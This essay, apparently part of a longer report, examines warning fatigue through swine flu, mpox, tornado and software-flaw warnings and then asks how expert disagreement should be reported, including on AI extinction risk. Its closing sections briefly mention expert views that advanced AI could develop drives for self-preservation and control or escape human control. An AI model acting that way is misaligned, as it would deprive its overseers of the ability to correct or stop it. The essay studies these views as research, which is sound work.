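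An agency can reduce alarm fatigue only by warning less often. It can limit the cry-wolf effect without warning less often, either by making its warnings more accurate or by explaining afterwards why nothing happened. People may say they are tired of warnings but still act on them, and most of the evidence from outbreaks concerns what they say.

### After swine flu

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico and the United States. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine, but many arrived after infections had peaked, and the disease turned out much milder than experts had expected. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, which tracked Swiss opinion, described the aftermath as a "crisis of public trust".

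In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), members of national parliaments complained that WHO had vastly overestimated the pandemic's seriousness, and that health authorities had wasted public money and frightened people for no reason. They feared that the public would lose confidence in health advice just before a worse disease arrived. A committee that reviewed WHO's conduct found some shortcomings but "no evidence of malfeasance" (Infection Control Today, *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*), and rejected the charge that WHO had acted to benefit vaccine makers (CIDRAP, *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*).

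WHO had correctly warned that a new virus would spread round the world, but it was too gloomy about how ill the virus would make people. Much of the public had suspected exaggeration from the start. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* (Rubin, Finn and colleagues, 2015) combined 39 British telephone surveys of 42,420 people from May 2009 to February 2010. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about swine flu. The share varied between 47 and 71 per cent across the surveys, with no lasting trend. The first five surveys took place before anyone in Britain had died of the disease, when nobody could know how mild it would be.

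The mildness of the 2009 pandemic therefore can't have created this scepticism. Earlier warnings, such as those about H5N1 in 2004, might have, but the surveys didn't ask about them. The sceptics were more likely to say they knew a lot about swine flu, but they did worse on a test of facts about it. People who had received the government's leaflet were no less sceptical than those who hadn't. Only about one in ten of the people interviewers spoke to completed a survey, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

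In *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018) used pharmacy records to follow seasonal flu vaccination over ten winters in a permanent sample of about 800,000 people. Uptake rose by 5 per cent among people aged 65 and over in the pandemic winter of 2009/10. The next winter it fell by 12 per cent in that group and, for most of the chronic illnesses studied, by 13 to 25 per cent among younger people who had them. Uptake did not recover in groups for which nothing else changed. By 2015/16, 48 per cent of older people were getting the vaccine, against an official target of 75 per cent.

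Part of the fall was a return to normal after a year of unusually high vaccination. Among older people, vaccination rose 5 per cent and then fell 12 per cent, which left it about 8 per cent below its level before the pandemic. Among younger people with respiratory diseases, it ended up 18 per cent below. These are still large drops, and Verger and colleagues attribute them to a lasting loss of confidence that began with the 2009 vaccination campaign, which many people in France had attacked.

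It is harder to say what people had lost confidence in. The campaign's critics objected to the vaccine and to how the government ran the campaign, as well as to the warnings. Flu vaccination fell among some groups in the Netherlands and Spain too, and Verger and colleagues mention disputes about whether the vaccine worked and a run of milder flu seasons as possible causes. People in different countries also responded very differently to the same WHO declaration. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) reports a telephone survey from around the turn of 2010, which found that 41 per cent of American adults had had the pandemic vaccine, compared with 12 per cent in France and 11 per cent in Germany.

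### Two emergencies over mpox

WHO declared mpox an international emergency on 23 July 2022 and again on 14 August 2024. Countries had reported more than 87,000 cases by the time WHO ended the first emergency in May 2023. Since the first declaration was not a false alarm, alarm fatigue would be a likelier explanation than the cry-wolf effect if people responded more weakly to the second.

But the second declaration is a poor test of either, because it concerned different people. The 2022 outbreak, mostly among men who have sex with men, reached dozens of countries that had rarely seen the virus. In 2024 the urgent problem was in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where many of the patients were children. Europeans who paid less attention in 2024 may have judged, correctly, that the danger was further away. Vaccination figures are also a poor test, because many of the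 men most at risk in Europe and North America had already had their doses, and people in Central Africa could not get vaccinated until doses arrived. A fair test would ask the same people the same questions during both emergencies, and would count only those who still needed the vaccine.

### Tornado warnings

Warning fatigue is easier to study with tornadoes. The US National Weather Service tells people to take shelter as soon as it issues a warning. Within about an hour, everyone knows whether a tornado came, and the agency records the result for each county. About three in four warnings are false alarms.

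A county's false alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that are false, and some studies link a high ratio to worse outcomes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes since 1986, adjusting for each one's strength and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more. Death counts don't depend on what people remember or say they would do, but they can't show whether the victims had ignored the warning.

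In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done in response to a tornado warning in their county within the past month. People were less likely to have acted in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. For each extra percentage point of false alarms, the odds that someone had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 5 per cent lower, so a ten-point difference would mean odds nearly 40 per cent lower. Trainor and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured a direct link between the false alarm ratio and what people did, and they urged caution in interpreting the result.

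One reason for caution is that Trainor and colleagues' respondents didn't seem to notice false alarms. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most of these areas were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict its residents' estimates. People may learn from experience without being able to put a figure on it. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms, which would make people less inclined to shelter anyway.

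A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. The average respondent thought that 39 per cent of local warnings were false. The true average for their counties was about 87 per cent, and nearly a third lived in counties where every warning had been false. The true percentage of false warnings did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. The number of warnings a county had received did not predict it either, which is evidence against alarm fatigue.

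Lim and colleagues also found that people who believed there were more false alarms were slightly more likely to have taken action. This may be because taking action makes people more aware of false alarms. Someone who takes shelter and comes out to a clear sky remembers the false alarm, while someone who stayed on the sofa may never learn there was one.

In the same surveys, 44 per cent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings and 38 per cent said they would second-guess them, but 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Most of these answers were predictions of their own behaviour, but they suggest that people can complain about a warning and still obey the next one.

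The studies may disagree partly because people mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked people what the term meant, 41 per cent described a justified warning that did not come true, while 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason. People who hold the first view have little reason to stop listening to warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) accordingly advises agencies to be open about their false alarms. It says this can limit scepticism, but also that people act less on warnings over time where the false alarm ratio stays high.

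Some local accounts suggest that false alarms do more harm than the averages show. After a tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. James Spann, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where nearly 80 per cent of warnings were false, had no doubt that the high ratio "killed people" that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters have since issued fewer false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and give less notice. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system gave more false alarms or missed more tornadoes trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

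The evidence most likely reflects a modest cry-wolf effect. Data on deaths and reported sheltering both suggest one, but the largest survey does not, and nobody has found a collapse in response like the one in the fable. NSSL's *Understanding the Roles of Complacency and Overlapping Societal Hazards* concluded that most people under a tornado warning do something, even if they only check their phones.

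### When is a warning worth giving?

Suppose that heeding a warning costs C and prevents a loss L if the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is real. The average loss is p × L if nobody gives a warning, and the cost is C if somebody does and everyone responds. A warning is therefore worth giving when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, used Aesop's villagers to compare the cost of responding to a warning with the loss it could prevent. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so responding costs $60. The wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. Since $60 is a tenth of $600, the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. As many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or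 three.

If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold for warning drops to 1 per cent. An agency that warned every time the chance was exactly 1 per cent would give, on average, 99 false alarms for each true one, and be right to do so. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, used the same figures on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, to argue that society is wrong to shame people for a single unfulfilled warning.

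But this assumes that everyone keeps responding. In an illustrative alternative model, each false alarm removes a fixed share of the remaining response. Nobody has shown that response falls so regularly, and it might recover with time or after a warning that came true.

| Response lost per false alarm | Left after 20 false alarms | Left after 99 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 14% |
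| 5% | 36% | Under 1% |

At 5 per cent, hardly anyone would still be listening when the hundredth warning came true. At 0.5 per cent, most people would.

False warnings do harm by weakening the response to later, better-founded ones. Suppose that the loss is again 100 times the cost, C, and that an agency could warn of twenty 2 per cent dangers before it has to warn of a 50 per cent one. With a full response, each weak warning would avert an average loss of 2C at a cost of C, for a net gain of C, and the strong warning would gain 49C. If the agency gives only the strong warning, it gains 49C. If it gives all the warnings, and the weak ones prove false and each reduce the remaining response by 0.5 per cent, it gains about 63C. If each reduces it by 5 per cent, the agency gains about 30C. The two policies gain the same amount when each false warning reduces the remaining response by a little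 over 2 per cent.

Whether the agency should speak up or stay silent therefore depends on small differences in how fast people lose patience. Nobody has measured that rate for warnings about AI. The tornado surveys suggest that a 5 per cent loss in response per false alarm is too high an estimate for tornadoes, at least if the loss is permanent. Counties in Lim's study averaged between twelve and thirteen warnings in five years, about eleven of them false. At 5 per cent each, eleven false alarms would cut the response by over 40 per cent, and Lim and colleagues would probably have seen a difference between counties with many warnings and counties with few.

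Roulston and Smith used a more general formula in which the share of people who respond depends on how sure the forecaster has to be before warning. In one version, 40 per cent of people respond if warnings go out at a 1 per cent chance, and 79 per cent respond if forecasters wait for a 30 per cent chance. Where the loss is 100 times the cost and confident forecasts are fairly common, the best threshold is then about 30 per cent instead of 1, and moving to it cuts the average cost by more than half. For rare events and very impatient people, the gain is under 5 per cent, because most of these people ignore anything short of near certainty, which forecasters can seldom offer. Roulston and Smith described the real relationship between false alarms and response as "poorly understood".

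Forecasters can try to avoid this problem by giving people the probability. A forecaster who only says "take shelter" has to guess how much listeners stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If the forecaster says there is a 30 per cent chance, listeners can judge both for themselves. In an experiment on winter weather, people trusted and followed warnings more when the warnings included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

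Listeners who forget the probability in a warning can still treat it as a false alarm. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist. Grace proposes keeping full records of what people and movements have predicted and scoring them. A single estimate like Hubinger's can't be tested for calibration this way.

The threshold is less useful for AI than for tornadoes. If L is the death of everyone, C/L is close to zero for almost any C, and the rule would justify a warning about nearly anything. C is also harder to agree on. Sheltering from a tornado might take twenty minutes in a cupboard, but heeding Coxon could mean halting work that many people expect to cure diseases. People who disagree about what AI is worth will therefore disagree about the threshold even if they agree about the probability.

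### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

The usual example is GPT-2, a text-writing program. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and at first published only a much smaller version. In a post called *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called its decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Headlines turned this into an AI that was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

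OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used for spam and fakery, not that it would cause catastrophe, and said how unsure it was. The warning did not come true for GPT-2 itself, but it describes fairly well what people did with later models. Even critics of the September 2026 warnings point to these harms. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent laws against fraud and against faked images that subvert democracy. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that AI promotes disinformation.

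Ball and Jones both accuse people in the AI industry of a poor record of predictions. Ball's article includes the claim that most of these predictions have been wrong, although he thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Jones argues that technology executives have repeatedly raised alarms about jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that none of it has happened. He thinks people no longer know which warnings to believe, which weakens even the ones he takes seriously, such as the warning that AI could help build biological weapons.

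The forecasts in Jones's essay that have missed their dates are all promises. In 2004 Bill Gates said that spam would disappear within two years, and fifteen years ago Elon Musk predicted that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. These are good evidence that technology executives are overconfident, but they don't show that anyone has predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has passed. The decade in Hubinger's forecast ends in 2036. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom Ball criticises, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a period that ends in 2043.

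This defence is sound, but it gives little reason to trust the forecasters, because a forecaster whose deadline is years away hasn't yet been right or wrong. Some campaigners have also behaved as though the danger were closer than it was. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict controls on AI models above a certain amount of training computation, when models above that level were already in public use and had caused no disaster. The public may mistake a precautionary proposal like this for a forecast. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said in December 2024 that people were beginning to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world hadn't ended.

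People have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over an early GPT model, and she was tempted to assure them that nobody had. She came to object to this usual answer because it wrongly assumes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. If researchers believe they have only one chance to raise the alarm, they will wait for a danger that nobody can deny, and by then it may be too late to act.

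### The attacks that did not come

It can be hard to tell whether a warning was false, even when the danger is near and technical. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models ("PHP rushes out emergency patches...", The Next Web, October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers, also using AI, would break into sites before their owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites ("PHP2Shell postmortem", TechTarget, December 2026).

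Five days later nobody had reported mass attacks, although attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable (SC Media UK, "PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive", October 2026).

The decoys prove that the flaws were real and that some attackers could use them, but they don't show whether the fear of mass attacks was excessive. Few attackers may have been interested, or so many owners may have installed the fixes or taken their sites offline that few easy targets remained. Some attackers may also have got in quietly, planning to return later. Investigators could learn more by checking the sites whose owners did nothing. If most of those escaped too, the fear was exaggerated, but if attackers broke into many of them, the warning probably protected the rest.

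When people heed a warning about a software flaw or an epidemic, they may prevent the event itself, and then a successful warning looks the same as a false one. Tornado researchers don't have this problem, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. Programmers spent years correcting the "millennium bug" in old software, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people decided that there had been nothing to fix. In the threshold model, every success of this kind would count as a false alarm and reduce the response to the next warning.

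AI warnings have the same problem on a larger scale. If governments and AI labs heeded Coxon and Hubinger and slowed down, and nothing terrible happened by 2036, some people would thank them and others would call them alarmists. Nobody could check what would have happened if the labs had carried on, whereas investigators can inspect the websites whose owners ignored the PHP warning. Smaller warnings are easier to check afterwards. For example, if a lab delays a model because it might help people make weapons, outside testers can later find out whether it would have.

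### Is the public tired of warnings about AI?

Polls up to 2025 show no sign that repeated warnings about AI have worn people out. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. Concern held steady between 2023 and 2025 even though prominent researchers and executives repeatedly warned of extinction during those years.

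The question is about daily life, though, and someone can be concerned about jobs or cheating in schools without having heard of superintelligence. A steady average could also hide some people growing more worried while others stopped paying attention. The series ends a year before the warnings of September 2026. To measure their effect, a pollster would need to have asked about extinction in the same words before and after Coxon resigned, and to ask again after news coverage faded.

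The attention Coxon received after years of similar statements is hard to reconcile with a simple form of alarm fatigue. But people share warnings to mock them as well as to pass them on. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, wrote one of the clearest statements of weariness in response to Coxon. She says that pandemic messages and missed climate deadlines have taught people like her to disbelieve even sincere alarms, though she doesn't claim that AI is harmless. On her account, people disbelieve AI researchers because of other people's false alarms, and the researchers could not prevent this by being more accurate themselves.

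Hendershott supports this with her own house, a century-old building on the ocean shore. She never believed warnings that the sea would take it, and she says her flood insurance premiums have risen much faster than the tides. Her lender may require the policy, but she is still insured against a danger she doesn't believe in. The public may similarly doubt warnings about AI but still want protection. Jones thinks people have become suspicious of every warning from the industry, but also reports that 89 per cent of them want AI regulated.

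## How should disagreement among experts be reported?

People who want protection from AI have to decide which experts to believe, because the experts contradict one another in public. Health officials also have to deal with public disagreement among experts in most outbreaks. Speakers usually lose little trust when they admit they don't know something, but open conflict between experts tends to reduce trust more.

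### Why conflict costs more

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications describing 68 experiments on 38,947 people, and groups the results by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect overall. Admitted gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. Most of the negative effects came from messages in which experts or studies disagreed, and no experiment found that disagreement had a positive effect overall.

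Gustafson and Rice counted how many results pointed each way without averaging the effect sizes, and many of the samples were very small. They also counted lower belief in the claim itself as a negative effect, but a reader who believes a claim less after learning that a third of specialists reject it has understood the report correctly. Conflict among experts is more worrying when it makes readers doubt scientists in general, or advice that nobody disputes.

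Disagreement may do more harm than a stated range because it gives people direct evidence against the claim. A range of 10 to 34 per cent comes from one source with one best estimate, but a second expert who says 2 per cent gives a competing estimate. People may also dislike conflict for its own sake. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Smithson, some people read that half the experts saw a risk in a substance and half did not. Others read that all the experts agreed that half the studies showed a risk. The evidence was equally divided in both versions, but people disliked the split between experts more and found those experts less credible.

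A later experiment suggests that scientists may lose some public trust even when they agree that the evidence is mixed. In *Understanding responses to different types of conflicting information about cancer prevention* (Iles, Gillman and colleagues, 2022), 1,027 American adults each read one of eight messages about red meat and cancer. Each message began by advising people to limit red meat or telling them that they didn't need to. It then described two expert sources presenting opposing evidence, two sources agreeing that the evidence was mixed, a single source changing its own advice, or, for the control group, no conflict. Trust in scientists fell both when the sources disagreed and when they agreed that the evidence was mixed. All three kinds of conflict led people to think that scientists agreed less, though a source changing its advice had the smallest effect.

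Readers who had first read that they should limit red meat became more willing to eat it after the conflicting information, and those who had first read the opposite became less willing. Mixed evidence and changed advice left people more fatalistic about cancer than disagreement between sources did, perhaps because when two sources disagree, one of them may still be right. A survey by Fakhari and Iles found nearly the reverse. People who thought experts contradicted one another at the same time were more fatalistic about what causes cancer, while people who thought advice changed over time were not. The survey can't show whether the perception or the fatalism came first, so the effect of conflict on fatalism is unsettled.

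Conflicting health information can make people doubt even advice that nobody disputes. The University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people’s receptivity to messages* (2021) reports that people who have seen such information are less receptive to widely recommended healthy habits. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower desire to share health information* describes an experiment with 3,920 people, covering six topics from breastfeeding to prostate screening, in which conflicting messages also made people less inclined to pass information on.

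### Giving advice while experts disagree

Markon and Lemyre (2013), in *Public Reactions to Risk Messages Communicating Different Sources of Uncertainty*, asked 434 Canadians to imagine a government message about a new micro-organism in tap water. The message said either that there was no risk and people should keep drinking the water, or that there was a risk and they should stop. It also either mentioned no uncertainty or stated that data were lacking, that the data conflicted or that experts disagreed. Readers rated the risk to their own health from 1 to 8.

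| What the message admitted | Average rating after "no risk, keep drinking" | Average rating after "risk, stop drinking" |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.15 | 5.56 |
| Lack of data | 3.69 | 5.43 |
| Conflicting data | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| Experts diverge | 4.49 | 4.67 |

When the government admitted that it lacked data, its advice influenced readers at least as much as when it admitted no uncertainty. When it admitted that experts disagreed, readers rated the risk about the same whichever advice they read. They seem to have ignored the government's advice and judged for themselves.

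Trust depended on the advice as well. When the government told readers to keep drinking, trust averaged 4.95 if it admitted a lack of data and 3.63 if it admitted that experts disagreed. When experts disagreed and the government advised people to stop, trust averaged 4.64. That is about half a standard deviation higher than 3.63, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Markon and Lemyre corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.076). Each message had only about 53 readers, recruited through email contacts. The result is a promising hint that people trust officials more during an expert dispute if officials advise precautions until it is settled.

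### Announcing how many experts agree

Officials can also say what share of experts hold the majority view. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, told 1,000 Americans that different shares of scientists agreed, such as 60, 80 or 98 per cent. Even modest dissent reduced support for the policy, and support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume scientists are nearly unanimous unless told otherwise. An official who truthfully announces that 80 per cent of experts agree may therefore win less support than one who says nothing.

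According to Gustafson and Rice, higher agreement raised support only among people who already had high trust in scientists. It lowered support among people with low trust, possibly because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion. Reporting high agreement can therefore backfire with the people officials most need to persuade.

Changing what people believe about experts is easier than changing what they want done. In an experiment with 2,167 people, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* found that stating the scientific consensus raised people's estimate of it by about 20 percentage points. A message disputing the consensus wiped out the gain, though warning people beforehand about politically motivated misinformation helped protect it. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a gain of about 10 points in perceived consensus on vaccination,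 but found no causal evidence that perceiving a stronger consensus leads people to support vaccination.

### Telling people beforehand that science changes

Forewarning also counteracts the loss of credibility that changed advice can cause. In October 2020, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages about COVID-19 (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, 2021). Some people read passages that stressed how advice had changed, for example that officials had first advised against masks and then recommended them. Others read similar passages that stressed what had stayed the same. The reminders of change lowered scientists' perceived expertise by 0.44 points and their perceived trustworthiness by 0.36 on a seven-point scale. They also made Canadians, but not Americans, less willing to download a contact-tracing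 app.

In a second study of 1,399 people, some first read an explanation of why guidance changes. It described knowledge as "evolving and improving" and invited them to imagine being a public health authority. Reminders that guidance had changed still worsened opinions of the authorities, but only among people who had not read the explanation.

In *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information*, Nagler, Gollust and colleagues (2023) had people read about how scientific discovery works before they saw conflicting claims about subjects such as alcohol and mammograms. Those people ended up with more positive attitudes to science. Gretton and Mastroianni point out that everyone in the experiment saw conflicting claims, so it can't show whether the explanation helped people cope with conflicting claims or just made them like science more. Nagler and colleagues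 want researchers to test messages over many exposures.

Explaining in advance why experts might disagree is less effective against partisanship. Gretton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read why historians might disagree before reading two conflicting accounts of an event. The explanation encouraged them to ask which account fitted the evidence better, but they still trusted the historian on their own side more.

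### "Close and prolonged contact"

During the hantavirus outbreak on the Hondius, experts disagreed about how the Andes strain passes from person to person. On 7 May 2026 Tedros said it had spread between people only in "close and prolonged contact", such as between intimate partners, household members, or patients and those caring for them. Goodman reported that Marrazzo, at a briefing the same day, urged humility about definitive statements on routes of transmission.

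Goodman contrasted Tedros's phrase with a study of the 2018 outbreak in Argentina, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, which documented infections after brief encounters. One person caught the virus at a birthday party after briefly greeting someone with symptoms on the way to the restroom. Stephen Kornfeld, who became the ship's doctor when his predecessor fell ill, said that some infected passengers had shared only communal spaces, such as the dining hall and a lecture area, with infected people. Kornfeld's cases are stronger evidence against "close" than against "prolonged", since a shared dinner can last for hours.

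A single infection after a quick greeting disproves the claim that the virus spreads only through prolonged contact, but not the weaker claim that prolonged contact is the usual route, which is probably what Tedros meant. Officials could have said that most people who caught the virus from someone else had spent a long time near that person, but that a few had caught it within moments. This wording is consistent with both positions.

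The wording mattered because it implied who was in danger. Joseph Allen, who studies exposure to environmental hazards at Harvard, warned that getting it wrong could lead people in quarantine to take the wrong precautions. The authorities were more cautious than Tedros's phrase implied and also monitored people who had only shared the ship or a flight with a patient. None of the American contacts caught the virus, which suggests that brief contact seldom spreads it but doesn't rule out that it can.

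### Raw milk

After H5N1 reached American dairy cattle in 2024, US agencies warned people not to drink raw milk. Coleman (2025), in *Deliberating the scientific evidence base for influenza transmission to raw milk consumers*, argues that the warning had no scientific basis because nobody has shown that people can catch influenza by drinking raw milk. Coleman, a consultant, reviewed 44 experiments, six on cells and 38 on animals.

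The animal studies in Coleman's own review gave mixed results on whether swallowing the virus causes illness. Monkeys stayed well after researchers put a very large dose into their stomachs, and ferrets stayed well after swallowing the virus in liquid. But ferrets fell ill after eating contaminated meat, and so did cats infected by mouth. Most of the doses that caused illness were very high, and nobody knows how they compare with the amount of virus in a glass of infected milk. Drinking infected milk also exposes the mouth and throat to the virus, which a dose put straight into the stomach does not.

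Coleman's strongest evidence is that no human case has been linked to raw milk, although a government survey suggests nearly 15 million Americans may drink it. Coleman concedes that the lack of reported illness doesn't prove there is no risk. Perhaps few of those people drank milk containing the virus. The California dairy that supplied Coleman's production figures sells up to 86,000 gallons a week, but its milk tested negative from April until early November 2024. After a positive result, the dairy began sending its milk for pasteurisation on 27 November, so its customers could have drunk infected milk for a few weeks at most.

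Other parts of the review deserve caution. Coleman takes some of the data from a raw-milk dairy. The review also endorses a claim that swine flu was not a human pandemic threat, but elsewhere lists 2009 among the influenza pandemics.

The agencies could defend their warning without proof that raw milk infects people with H5N1. Heat destroys the virus, some animals had caught it by mouth, and raw milk can carry other dangerous germs such as salmonella. Most people give up little by drinking pasteurised milk, so a small chance of infection is enough to justify the advice. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Coleman wants evidence of harm before officials warn people, while the agencies want evidence of safety before they stop. Officials who called the danger "theoretical" didn't explain this disagreement. It would have been clearer to say that they knew of nobody who had caught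 H5N1 from milk, that some animals had caught it by mouth, and that they were advising caution until researchers had tested more raw-milk drinkers.

Weekly retail sales of raw milk rose by 25 to 61 per cent compared with the year before, and Coleman takes this as evidence that the warnings caused mistrust. Publicity could also explain part of the rise, and the California dairy's production had been growing since 2019.

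### One voice or open dissent

Gretton and Mastroianni suggest that experts present a united front where they genuinely agree. Markon and Lemyre recall that after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, scientists gave British sheep farmers uniform estimates of contamination across a wide area. The farmers could see large differences between places on their own farms and stopped believing the scientists. A false consensus is also hard to keep up, as when Marrazzo contradicted Tedros's confident statement within hours.

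Experts can often agree about what to do while disagreeing about the facts. Tedros and Marrazzo could both have supported quarantine for the passengers, whatever they thought about a greeting at a party. When experts agree in this way, an agency can give one piece of advice and openly describe the dispute behind it. Markon and Lemyre's tap-water experiment suggests that people will accept this more readily if the advice is cautious.

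Open dissent can also mislead through false balance, when two positions are presented as equally well supported but are not. According to Gustafson and Rice, stories that cast doubt on vaccine safety made readers more doubtful about vaccines and more likely to think that scientists disagreed. In another experiment they describe, a message that included the doubt but also stated which position the evidence favored made readers more confident that scientists were sure. Gretton and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning about false balance, given before a fictitious television debate, made the unscientific arguments against vaccination less persuasive.

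These remedies are harder to apply to AI. A reporter covering vaccines and autism can say that the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. The AI Impacts surveys show that AI researchers are divided on the risk of extinction, with many between the extremes. A debate between one expert who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses it would leave out this middle group.

### Two camps

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how familiar they were with technical terms. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field called this seeing AI as a "controllable tool". People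 who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The camps overlap more than these names suggest. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

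Field also linked low concern with unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that an AI pursuing almost any goal would also seek things such as its own survival. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but those are the respondents who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term less well were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

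Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI's dangers because they don't know the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship. The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a lack of knowledge could be used to explain either view. Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

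Field's survey took place before February 2025, and about nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply. Only 27 per cent of respondents agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field notes that breakthroughs can change experts' beliefs quickly, so some might answer differently now.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

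The best-known version of this dispute divides three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Yoshua Bengio also argues that AI could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun put the chance below 1 per cent in 2023, and in 2024 rejected the idea that an intelligent system would want to take control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) still lists all three among experts whose outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

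If the public hears only that the three disagree, it learns little more than that the question is open. It is more useful to report that LeCun doubts a specific step in the argument, from intelligence to a desire for control. Hinton and LeCun could agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 and still disagree about the danger because of that step.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and experts nominated by some thirty governments help oversee it. Its January 2025 edition described broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but a wide spread of opinion about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This summary starts with what experts agree on and includes the middle position that a television debate leaves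 out. But "some" could mean three experts or three hundred, so readers can't tell how opinion is distributed. The chapter on loss of control is more helpful because it separates the question of whether future systems will be able to undermine human control from the question of whether they would use that ability.

### A form for reporting a dispute

Reports on the outbreak disputes and the AI dispute can all state what both sides accept, where and why they disagree, and what finding would change either side's mind.

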